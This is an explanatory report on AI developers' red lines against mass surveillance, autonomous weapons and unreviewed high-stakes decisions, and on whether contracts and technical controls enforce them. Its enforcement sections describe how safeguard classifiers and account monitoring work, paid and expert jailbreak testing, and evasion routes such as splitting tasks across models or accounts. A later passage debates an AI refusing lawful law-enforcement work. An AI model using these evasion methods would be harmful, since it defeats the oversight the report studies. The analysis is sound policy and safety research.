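# AI companies' red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions, and whether contracts and technical controls can enforce them

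## What the companies forbid and how a customer can be held to it

Companies that develop large AI models publish rules on what customers may do with them, usually called a usage policy or acceptable use policy. Most of the text covers ordinary abuse such as fraud, malware and sexual images of children. Developers need these rules because they cannot determine in advance what a general-purpose model will be used for, since a system that summarises a firm's email can also sort through a city's phone-location records.

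AI companies and their critics use the term "red lines" for the most important prohibitions, the uses that a company says it will not permit for any customer, or for a named class of customers such as armed forces. The plainest list is in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a statement published on 28 February. OpenAI rules out use of its technology for "mass domestic surveillance", "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and for "high-stakes automated decisions" such as social credit scoring. OpenAI adds that several other leading developers generally share these limits.

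An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. A high-stakes automated decision is one that a system makes without meaningful human review and that seriously affects a person, for instance their benefits or liberty. Mass domestic surveillance means monitoring a country's own residents on a large scale, though definitions differ on exactly what it covers.

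Few people outside the industry paid attention to these limits until the US military asked one company to give them up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up all its usage restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 27 February President Trump told all federal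 agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that allows the government to exclude a supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department the next day.

Each side had a serious argument. Hegseth called Anthropic's worries "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but he wanted suppliers who would never hold a veto over the Department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the military makes military decisions. He objected that Claude could not yet do some of this work reliably, and that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI changed what a government can learn from the data it holds. The EFF, a US digital-rights group, urged Anthropic to hold firm and observed that technology companies often fail to live up to their published commitments, for reasons including profit. Hegseth's and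 Amodei's arguments both depend on what those commitments forbid and whether they bind anybody.

### The current policies side by side

Six companies matter most here. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December 2024 and applies to the Google products that refer to it. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, now trades as SpaceXSI, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) dates from August. Meta attaches a policy to each of its downloadable Llama models, most recently the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* covers the models that Microsoft rents out through its cloud, including OpenAI's.

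| Company and date of policy | Surveillance | Weapons | High-stakes decisions | Exceptions for governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | No monitoring or profiling with private data "without their authorization"; no "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | National security, police and intelligence uses need OpenAI's "review and approval"; "case-by-case exceptions" |
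| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | No tracking "without that person's consent", including "facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing" | No work to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons" | "A qualified person must meaningfully review" the recommendation; police and criminal justice decisions banned outright | Contracts may "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers |
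| Google, 17 December 2024 | No use that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | No weapons clause; a ban on facilitating "violence" | No automated decisions with "material detrimental impact on individual rights without human supervision" | None by name; exceptions for any user where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh harms |
| SpaceXSI (xAI), 14 August 2026 | No surveillance clause; bans on "espionage", "stalking" and breaches of privacy | No "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" | No "high-stakes automated decisions" affecting safety, rights or well-being | None stated |
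| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | No "espionage" | No "military, warfare" uses | No use to "violate the law or others' rights" | US national security agencies and their contractors, by separate announcement |
| Microsoft, 1 April 2025 | No "ongoing surveillance" or "persistent tracking" without "valid consent" | No weapons clause; a ban on any use that "can inflict harm" | No consequential decisions "without appropriate human oversight" | Some lawful government uses of sensitive and biometric data; facial recognition barred to US state and local police |

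For ordinary customers, the rules on surveillance depend mainly on consent and hardly at all on scale. A landlord who uses Claude to track one tenant without consent breaks Anthropic's policy, just as a firm that tracks a million people does. This makes the commercial rule much stricter than the red line. The consent requirement also explains why governments seek separate terms, since police forces and spy agencies almost never have the consent of the people they watch.

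Those separate terms introduce the word "mass" and set a looser test. OpenAI's usage policy refers government customers to its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which defines mass domestic surveillance as a government's "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring directed at people within its own jurisdiction. The definition also covers using AI to infer sensitive traits and disadvantage people because of them, to retaliate against the lawful exercise of rights, and to fabricate evidence. It protects foreigners living in the country as well as citizens, but it sets no threshold for the number of people or the volume of data. A programme with statutory authority and some constraint falls outside the main clause, however many residents it covers. Anthropic's public policy does not define mass surveillance.

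Smaller qualifiers also narrow the bans. OpenAI and Microsoft both ban systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime, but only when the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or personal traits. A police department could argue that the ban no longer applies if it adds an old arrest record to the inputs. Microsoft also exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone already linked to a crime by objective facts, a limit that is clearer and easier to defend.

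The six policies differ most on weapons. Anthropic's long, specific clause bars customers from writing software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and from mounting weapons on drones or other unmanned platforms. OpenAI's policy covers the same uses in a few words. SpaceXSI's names only biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons, so a customer who designs a conventional missile breaks it only if the work counts as critically harming human life or destroying property. Google and Microsoft have no weapons clause in these documents, though Microsoft's customers must also obey its general product terms. Google's best-known weapons pledge, which it withdrew in 2025, was part of its AI principles, a statement about the company's own conduct.

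OpenAI's rule for governments is narrower than the red line of February. In the Principles, the company declines to support systems that "autonomously identify, select, and engage targets" without "appropriate levels of human authorization". Under this rule, people must set the conditions of deployment (the type of target, the area, the duration and the constraints on use) but need not decide on each action. A commander might, for example, set a drone to attack armoured vehicles in one valley for six hours and leave it to pick out and strike individual vehicles by itself. That is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, and a plain reading of the February red line would exclude it. The Principles could allow it after what OpenAI calls "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI has a reasonable case for the change. A commander who understands the target type and the area may exercise more real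 judgment than a tired operator who approves every strike on a screen, and the Principles require that judgment be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". Still, a reader who knows only the red line would expect a prohibition that the Principles do not contain.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all require a human to be involved in high-stakes automated decisions, but they define that role differently. Anthropic's rule is the most exact. In eleven areas, from credit and housing to asylum, a person with suitable training and the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. The customer must also tell the affected person that AI played a part. Some favourable outcomes, such as paying an insurance claim, need no review. OpenAI requires "human review" in twelve areas but does not define it. Google requires "supervision" and Microsoft requires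 "oversight", and either word could cover one employee watching a dashboard while software decides thousands of cases. SpaceXSI's clause does not mention a human. Read literally, it bans every high-stakes automated decision, but it appears in a list of ways of "not complying with laws or regulations", so a customer could argue that a lawful automated decision does not breach it.

### How the policies treat governments

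OpenAI and Anthropic both allow exceptions for government customers, but on different terms. OpenAI requires every national security, intelligence or police customer to obtain its approval, and it may grant exceptions limited to one partner, one use and stated conditions. All customers must still comply with its Principles on human judgment and on mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government's mission and legal authority if "in Anthropic's judgment" the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate. Its public policy sets no minimum restrictions for these contracts. It does not require them to keep even the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop in 2026, so a reader has to look for those limits in the company's statements and contracts.

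According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the exception allowed the Department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. The policy for the Department still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's public policy is therefore a poor guide to what the military may do with its models. The public ban on "battlefield management", for example, shows only what other customers may not do.

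Microsoft writes its exceptions into individual rules. For example, customers may not infer a person's race or religion without explicit consent, but a government body may do so lawfully if it is subject to judicial oversight in a country with "a fair and independent judiciary". The Code does not specify who decides whether a judiciary is fair. Microsoft is also the only one of the six companies to set a stricter rule for a particular class of police. It bans facial recognition by or for US state and local forces.

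Meta made its exception by announcement. According to TechRadar, Meta offered Llama in November 2024 to US agencies and contractors for national security work, with Lockheed Martin and Oracle among the partners, while the policy attached to the model still prohibited "military, warfare" and espionage. In one of Meta's examples, Oracle was using the model to compile aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for government agencies and their partners who are unsure whether the licence permits their intended use. Google's exception is the widest as written, because it is open to any user and Google alone weighs the public benefit against the harm.

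SpaceXSI's policy contains no exception for governments, but a separate contract can replace that policy, so a ministry might not have to follow the same rules as a private subscriber.

### What has changed since 2021

OpenAI's changelog shows how quickly such rules change. In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI reviewed customers' applications. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register them and switched to automated and manual monitoring after the fact. The policy in force during 2023 listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI dropped those words in a rewrite that the changelog describes as making the policies "clearer" and adding guidance for particular services. Sumability's newsletter summary *OpenAI Updates AI Policies, Allows Some Military Uses* reported, as the changelog did not, that OpenAI had folded specific bans into broad principles such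 as not harming others and no longer specifically banned military use.

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The 2026 text replaces "decisions" with "actions", which OpenAI defines to include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person, so the rule now covers an AI agent that files a document or moves money. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* presented the company's August 2025 law-enforcement wording as a clearer statement of existing limits. It discussed the high-risk requirements under consumer-facing uses, whereas the current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the company's last rewrite as a simplification that added no new policies and left enforcement unchanged.

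None of these companies needed a customer's agreement to make the changes.

### How a policy becomes part of a contract

A usage policy on a website binds a customer only when a contract makes it part of the agreement. Contracts usually do this through incorporation by reference, a sentence that treats another document as if the parties had copied it out in full. Meta's terms for the hosted version of its models, in the August 2026 text preserved by ConductAtlas, make the separate acceptable use policy "incorporated by reference herein". The customer accepts both documents by clicking a button or using the service. Meta does the same for downloadable models through licences such as the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024).

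Other documents about a model do not bind the customer in this way. Developers often publish a model card, which describes what a model is meant for and where it performs badly. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that terms of service generally do not refer to them, so describing a use as out of scope in the card does not prohibit it. Likewise, a red line announced in a blog post or a chief executive's interview binds the customer only if the company also writes it into the agreement.

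Which agreement applies depends on how the customer reaches the model. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover people who use Grok on the company's own site and apps. Businesses sign different terms, and people who use Grok inside the social network X fall under X's terms. When a business builds the model into its own product, the developer usually has no contract with the product's users and relies on the business to pass the rules down. A business contract from xAI requires the customer to include an acceptable use policy in its agreements with its own users, and Meta makes its customers answer for what their users do. Each additional intermediary weakens the developer's position, because the developer must learn of a breach from a company that profits from the user who committed it. Military customers often get the model through a contractor or a cloud provider.

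Standard terms also let the company change the rules without the customer's agreement. SpaceXSI reserves the right to modify its terms. Microsoft makes customers responsible for complying with "the most current Code of Conduct". The business-software firm Salesforce (2025) makes updates to its AI policy effective on posting and treats any violation as a material breach, meaning one serious enough to let the other side end the contract. A company can use this power to close a loophole quickly, but it can just as easily delete a prohibition that outsiders were counting on.

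Large customers negotiate their own terms instead of accepting the standard ones, and the contract they sign can displace all or part of the usage policy. An order-of-precedence clause settles which document takes precedence if they conflict. World Labs' *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) provides that if it conflicts with the terms of service, "the AUP prevails."

A government can ask for its own terms to take precedence over the supplier's usage policy. Suppose a defence ministry signs a contract that permits all lawful purposes and also attaches the supplier's usage policy, which bans weapons work. The ministry then uses the model to write fire-control software, which its national law allows. If the usage policy takes precedence, the ministry is in breach and the supplier may cut it off. If the government's clause takes precedence, the ministry is not in breach, even though the policy's wording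 is the same, and the supplier may itself break the contract by cutting the ministry off. If the contract doesn't say which terms take precedence, US courts tend to follow the rules in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a standard summary of American contract law. Under those rules, specific terms outweigh general ones, and negotiated terms outweigh standard terms. The second rule usually favours a customer with the bargaining power to negotiate its own terms.

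A negotiated contract can also fix which version of the policy applies. Later restrictions apply to the customer if the agreement refers to the policy "as updated from time to time", but if it attaches the version of a certain date, the company cannot change the rules without the customer's consent.

### Who can enforce it

As a rule, only the AI company can enforce its terms against a customer, usually by restricting or closing the account. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow its access, suspend it or terminate it. Microsoft may withdraw a service "at Microsoft's sole discretion". SpaceXSI may suspend a consumer without notice, and its terms require users to cover the company's losses and legal costs if their violation leads to a claim. In principle a company could also sue for damages, but it would have to prove a loss of its own, and a customer that secretly tracked its own employees has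 probably cost the AI company nothing.

A company may use any of these powers but has no duty to. If it discovers a breach by its largest customer, it may decide to do nothing, and the contract gives outsiders no way to object.

The person most affected by a breach of a usage policy is usually not a party to the agreement. Someone whom police wrongly detained on a model's recommendation, for example, has no contract with the model's developer. American contract law lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give that person enforceable rights. Anyone else who would have benefited from performance is an incidental beneficiary and has no claim under the contract. Usage policies read as conditions on access, and courts would not readily find in them a promise to the public. Many commercial contracts also expressly rule out third-party rights. The detained person may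 still have a good case against the police under constitutional, privacy or discrimination law, which applies whether or not the developer has a policy, but cannot enforce the policy's restrictions where they go further than the law.

Secrecy makes these rules harder to enforce because most people never find out which model a government or an employer used on them. They therefore cannot report a breach, although several companies offer an address for such reports. A regulator could treat a false public promise about safeguards as a deceptive trade practice. That might punish the AI company for misdescribing its controls, but it would not make the customer stop the forbidden use.

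### Controls that do not depend on the customer's word

A company can enforce a contract only after a customer has broken it and someone has noticed. Companies therefore add technical controls, which are features built into a model or its hosting that can detect, refuse or block a prohibited use.

Developers train their models to refuse prohibited requests. Many describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to make outputs that violate the usage policy less likely, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a longer study than Stanford's of the same title. In this method, people's ratings steer a model's behaviour during training.

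The companies run classifiers, separate models that score prompts or outputs for signs of forbidden use. Google's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) lists automated classifiers as part of how the company looks for violations by its cloud customers.

The companies monitor accounts for patterns over time that no single request would reveal. This requires access to records of use, so Meta's terms require it to retain customers' content to the extent needed to find violations.

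AI companies also choose where the model runs. In a cloud-only deployment, the model stays in data centres and the customer reaches it over a network, where the operator can keep controls running. In an edge deployment, a copy runs on a device in the field, such as a drone. OpenAI cites cloud-only deployment as a safeguard in its agreement with the Department of War, reasoning that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

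A control of this kind applies regardless of the user's legal position. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because they were using the commercial model, whose safeguards did not distinguish them from other users. Anthropic worked with its partners to restore access for the agency's work. With Claude Gov, the military version, Anthropic had no technical means of stopping forbidden work. A monitor recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit".

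Five tests show how far a red line constrains a particular customer:

1. Promise: what did the company say publicly that it would not permit, and how did it define the terms? A limit on "unconstrained" monitoring is a different promise from a limit on monitoring.
2. Contract: what did this customer agree to? The answer may lie in the usage policy, in a negotiated clause that overrides it, or in a contract between two other companies.
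3. Detection: could the company find out about a breach? It needs to see prompts, outputs or account records, or to have someone inside the customer's operation who will tell it.
4. Power to stop: could the company end the use once it knew? Closing a cloud account takes minutes. A copy that already runs on the customer's own hardware may be out of reach, and a legal right to terminate is worth less if the government can punish the supplier for using it.
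5. Outcome: what happened in practice? The evidence may be a closed account, a court judgment or a customer that carried on. A lack of reported breaches is weak evidence of compliance wherever the company had no means of detecting one.

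## Ordinary commercial accounts and how breaches are found and punished

An AI company has the most control over customers who sign up on its standard terms and use the model over the internet, because every prompt and reply passes through its own systems and it can close the account. According to the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations by the non-profit Partnership on AI, providers that host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. If a company cannot enforce a red line on these accounts, it is unlikely to be able to enforce it on a military network, where it may see nothing.

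### From a prompt to a ban

The model may itself refuse a prohibited request. If it starts to answer, a classifier can still stop the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a system Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

While Claude writes, a small detector called a linear probe converts Claude's activations, the internal numbers the model computes to produce each word, into a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses these numbers, so Anthropic can run it on every exchange. The system averages the score over a run of words, so one odd word does not stop an answer.

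If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, a version of the small Claude Haiku 4.5 model that Anthropic trained for this job. This classifier reads the prompt and the reply together, because a reply can look innocent without the question. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's, and stops the reply if the result is too high. Anthropic can set the probe to flag generously because a false alarm there only uses some extra computing. In a month of live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. A false alarm at the second stage deprives a user of an answer, so that threshold has to be much stricter.

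Blocking a reply doesn't close the user's account, so the company still has to decide what to do about the user. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes an unusually full description that OpenAI published in 2024 of how it finds and punishes violations. Classifiers and fixed rules pick out content that might violate OpenAI's policies. Human reviewers check that the classifiers block the right material, and staff investigate odd patterns in traffic from developers' software. A user who repeatedly asks for prohibited content may get a warning, a temporary suspension or, in severe cases, a ban.

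Anthropic also relies on user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the Claude features subject to that law. These reports can't do much about surveillance, since the only person who sees the conversation has no reason to report it.

Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists reasons for a ban, which include repeated violations of the usage policy, signing up from an unsupported country and breaking the terms of service. A banned user can appeal through a form. They can also still log in to export their data, so they keep whatever the model has already produced.

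### How well the classifiers perform

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system of this type increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai.

The 2026 system costs far less to run and refuses fewer queries. Anthropic tested it on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning that it scored queries without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. That is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals, because some of the flagged queries may have been harmful. Cunningham and colleagues put the computing cost at 3.5% of the cost of the previous generation of classifiers, not of the cost of running the model. If the previous generation cost about as much as Anthropic's first system, the new one adds less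 than 1% to the cost of running Claude.

The catch rate is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many harmful requests real traffic contains. Anthropic paid testers to attack the system. Each looked for one method to make Claude answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious flaw, meaning a method that made Claude answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No method made it answer all eight. Testers had found serious flaws in the previous generation at nearly four times that rate per attempt. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attacks, roughly 1.4% succeeded against the best probe alone. The probe and the larger classifier did better together.

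These are strong results, but the paper reports that an intermediate version of the system had also held up against the paid testers. Expert attackers outside that programme then beat it with methods that worked across most of the questions, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. A state security agency trying to get round a classifier would have more in common with those experts than with a typical paid tester.

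All of these figures concern weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's comparable system has a similar focus, and its first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology. Neither of the two Anthropic papers reports a result for surveillance, and there is good reason to expect a worse one. Few ordinary users ask how to make a nerve agent, and the answer is dangerous whoever receives it. But a request to match a list of names against travel bookings could come from an airline's fraud team, a detective with a warrant or a government tracking a minority. These requests differ in legal authority and consent, and neither shows up reliably in the text.

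Child abuse images are easier to detect automatically than surveillance requests. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for such images in the first half of 2026, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Of these, 12,614 came from comparing files with digital fingerprints of known images, and 2,018 from a classifier trained to recognise new ones. Surveillance requests cannot be matched against a library of known examples in this way, because whether the same words are a breach depends on which customer sends them.

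### Why most flags would be false

When breaches are rare, most of the conversations that even a good classifier flags can be false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company handles 10 million conversations, 100 of which serve surveillance, and that its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real.

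The company could block every flagged reply, but that would wrongly refuse about 10,000 requests. It could instead send the flags to human reviewers, who would need about 840 hours, at five minutes per flag, to find the 90 real cases. They would still have to guess whether the customer had legal authority. Even if the false-alarm rate were halved, about 5,000 false alarms would remain and only one flag in 57 would be real.

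Evaluating accounts instead of single conversations helps much more. With the same classifier, an innocent user who has 20 conversations has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.02% chance of two or more. Someone who uses 20 conversations for surveillance would get about 18 flags. Companies therefore have a statistical reason to act on repeated violations.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, which they don't. A journalist who covers police technology would set off the same classifier repeatedly. A customer who spread the work over 20 accounts might get at most one flag on each.

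### Accounts that OpenAI banned for surveillance work

OpenAI has published several cases in which it found users doing surveillance work and banned them. In the earliest, described in *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), a group of accounts that probably originated in China used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for social media monitoring tools and to debug the tools' code. The tools ran on other companies' models.

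In OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), published that October, one user wanted promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The tool would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for what the user called extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for an early-warning system for travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The system would have compared transport bookings with police records to spot people classed as "high-risk", which the user did not define. OpenAI could not confirm whether any government had used either tool.

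Other users in the October report tried to identify particular people. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the funders' or organisers' names.

In June 2026 OpenAI reported a further case in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. A group of accounts that mostly produced propaganda also asked ChatGPT to outline a system for monitoring public opinion, which would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but gave no ideas for collecting it. That was a sensible limit, although such a system also needs storage.

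These cases show that OpenAI can find surveillance work on ordinary accounts and acts on it. They are weaker evidence about how much it misses. OpenAI called its October findings a "limited snapshot" and based them on a selection of the accounts it had banned. Neither the October report nor the June 2026 report gives a catch rate or a false-alarm rate. The users also made detection easier by describing their clients and purposes in their prompts, details a more careful user would have left out.

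OpenAI gave up little by banning these users. All of them had apparent links to China, where OpenAI does not allow access to its models, and those in the June 2026 case had used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get access. OpenAI could have banned them for that alone. A harder test would be banning a large paying customer, or a police force in a country where OpenAI does business, that had a lawyer's letter saying its monitoring was legal.

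Most of the banned users wanted help planning or selling a surveillance tool, and the monitoring would have run elsewhere. A ban at that stage can slow a project but does not shut down any monitoring.

### What the totals of banned accounts can show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of the accounts it bans. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025). The total fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025) and rose to 1.45 million in the second half (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026). For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

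That comes to about 63,000 bans a day, far too many for people to examine individually, so automated systems must decide most of them. Of the banned users, 398,000 appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. In the second half of 2024 it had reversed about 4%. The increase could mean that Anthropic now bans more people by mistake or reviews appeals more generously. Since only about 3% of banned users appealed, nobody outside the company can work out how many bans were wrong.

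The totals show even less about red lines, because Anthropic does not break them down by reason. A ban for planning mass surveillance counts the same as a ban for signing up from an unsupported country. Anthropic has also changed its description of what leads to a ban. In August 2025 it mentioned only usage policy violations, while the January 2026 edition added breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. Anthropic may have counted such bans all along, but the four totals may not be comparable. One person can also open hundreds of accounts. The published figures are not enough to tell whether a jump from 1.45 million to 11.4 million reflects a wave of automated sign-ups, better detection or more misuse.

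### What outside reviewers have found

Wan and colleagues' 2025 index scores companies on what they disclose, and five of its 100 indicators concern usage policies. Two cover who may use the model and for what, and every company in the index met both. The other three cover how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and whether its rules differ between regions. Anthropic met all five indicators, Google and Amazon met four, OpenAI and xAI met three, and Meta met two. Meta therefore met neither of the two enforcement indicators, and OpenAI and xAI met at most one. Microsoft declined to take part.

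OpenAI's disclosure was detailed in 2024, but Wan and colleagues found it much less detailed in the documentation for o3, the company's main model in the 2025 index. They quote a statement that the model can refuse to call the image generator when a prompt may violate policy. OpenAI may well have kept its reviewers and warning system, but a customer or regulator could no longer confirm this from that document.

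Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the evidence for a safety index of AI companies, notes that Anthropic regularly publishes reports on real misuse, including how it detected the misuse and how it responded. Partnership on AI rated the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" and everyone else's as "limited". It found that providers report child abuse material but that the prevalence of other kinds of misuse, which include surveillance, "remains unknown".

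All of these reviews measure disclosure, so a company could get full marks for explaining its enforcement process and still let its biggest customers break its rules.

### What the company cannot see

Even when a company hosts the model, it cannot always review how customers use it. Some business customers negotiate agreements that stop the provider from storing their prompts and replies, and hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still score each exchange as it happens and block a reply, but a human reviewer may have no transcript to read, and there may be nothing to investigate if a tip arrives three months later. The provider can reduce this problem by keeping the exchanges its classifier flags, but reviewers then see only those exchanges, and the classifier may not recognise surveillance.

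Many customers use a model through another company's cloud, as when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The cloud company knows who the customer is and handles the traffic. How much of this the developer sees depends on a contract between the two companies, which outsiders usually cannot read.

Resellers and app makers create a similar problem. The developer may see one account that sends millions of requests and know nothing about the thousands of people behind it. IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack key information about what their customers' users do with the models. Punishment is also more awkward, because banning a reseller cuts off its innocent customers too.

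A user can also divide a task into parts that look harmless separately. Designing a database and translating a list of search terms, for example, are both ordinary office work. If both requests come from one account, an investigator may connect them. If they go to different companies, each company sees only part of the task. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that hostile users may turn to different models at different stages of their work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about threats. This should help with known offenders, but it cannot cover work that someone does on a model running on their own computer.

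### The refusals to US law enforcement contractors

*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic had recently enforced its surveillance rule by declining requests from contractors who worked with US federal law enforcement agencies, because it would not make an exception for tasks such as surveillance of US citizens. The limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The article, published by the news site Semafor in September 2025, relied on two anonymous senior officials, and Anthropic declined to comment.

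One official said that Anthropic was in effect making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies work. Both officials worried that the company enforced its rules selectively, according to its politics, and kept its terms vague so that it could interpret them broadly. Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" for law enforcement, whereas OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which seemed to allow monitoring with legal authority. Albergotti added that an agency could pay for a model and only then discover that it was not allowed to use the model for part of its work, which does not happen with a spreadsheet program.

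The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair. The policy, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, barred customers from tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications "without their consent". A contractor who read that clause could have predicted the refusal. The policy is less clear about borderline work, such as summarising phone records that police already hold under a warrant. The charge of political bias is hard to assess because the article describes no comparable request that Anthropic had granted to someone else.

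The officials have a stronger case on who should decide. Courts and legislatures already supervise the police, and a company that refuses lawful work substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Anthropic could answer that it published its terms in advance and that an agency can buy from someone else. That answer was weaker than usual in 2025. The officials told Albergotti that in some cases the Claude models on Amazon's GovCloud, a cloud service for government work, were the only top-tier models cleared for top secret use.

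The episode is good evidence that Anthropic would turn down business to keep this rule. It shows little about whether Anthropic could detect a breach, because the contractors asked first. A contractor who went ahead without asking, through Amazon's cloud, would have faced only whatever monitoring that arrangement allowed.

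## High-stakes automated decisions and the rule that a human must review them

The rule on high-stakes automated decisions is the hardest of the three red lines for an AI company to police, because it governs what a customer does with the model's answer. Suppose a housing association asks a model to rank 20 applications for a flat. The association complies with OpenAI's policy if a housing officer checks the ranking against the files before deciding, but breaks it if software automatically emails a rejection to the bottom 19. The prompt and the reply are identical in both cases, so a classifier that reads only them can't distinguish the two.

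AI agents make this slightly easier, because when the model itself sends the rejections, that step passes through the AI company's systems. OpenAI bars people who use its ChatGPT agent from making automated decisions in sensitive areas "without human involvement", but even when the agent sends the rejections, OpenAI cannot see whether an officer approved the list on paper beforehand.

### What the policies require of customers

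The employment decisions that Anthropic says need human review include screening and ranking candidates, dismissing workers, and setting their shifts, hours or pay. A restaurant chain that uses Claude to write its weekly rota therefore needs a manager to check it. In insurance, the rule covers decisions such as pricing a policy and deciding a claim. A benefits office needs a reviewer before it acts on a recommendation to refuse, cut or suspend a payment. In law, medicine and finance, the rule also covers personal advice, such as a recommended drug dose or a tip to buy a particular share. The reviewer needs suitable training, and a licence if the law requires one for the work.

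A human need not review favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but must review partial payments. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time, because an insurer already has a financial reason to catch overpayments and much less reason to catch underpayments.

The review rule also excludes internal summaries or analysis that are "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered", which leaves a wide gap. An employer could have Claude summarise 500 CVs, including each candidate's weaknesses, and give a clerk ten minutes to pick 20 from the summaries. Claude's summaries would largely determine who was picked, even though Claude had not recommended anyone.

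OpenAI lists areas, such as insurance and "essential government services", but leaves the customer to work out which decisions in those areas need human review. The clause does not require the customer to tell the affected person that AI played a part. Under a separate OpenAI rule for law and medicine, anyone who offers others a tool for tailored advice that requires a licence must involve a licensed professional.

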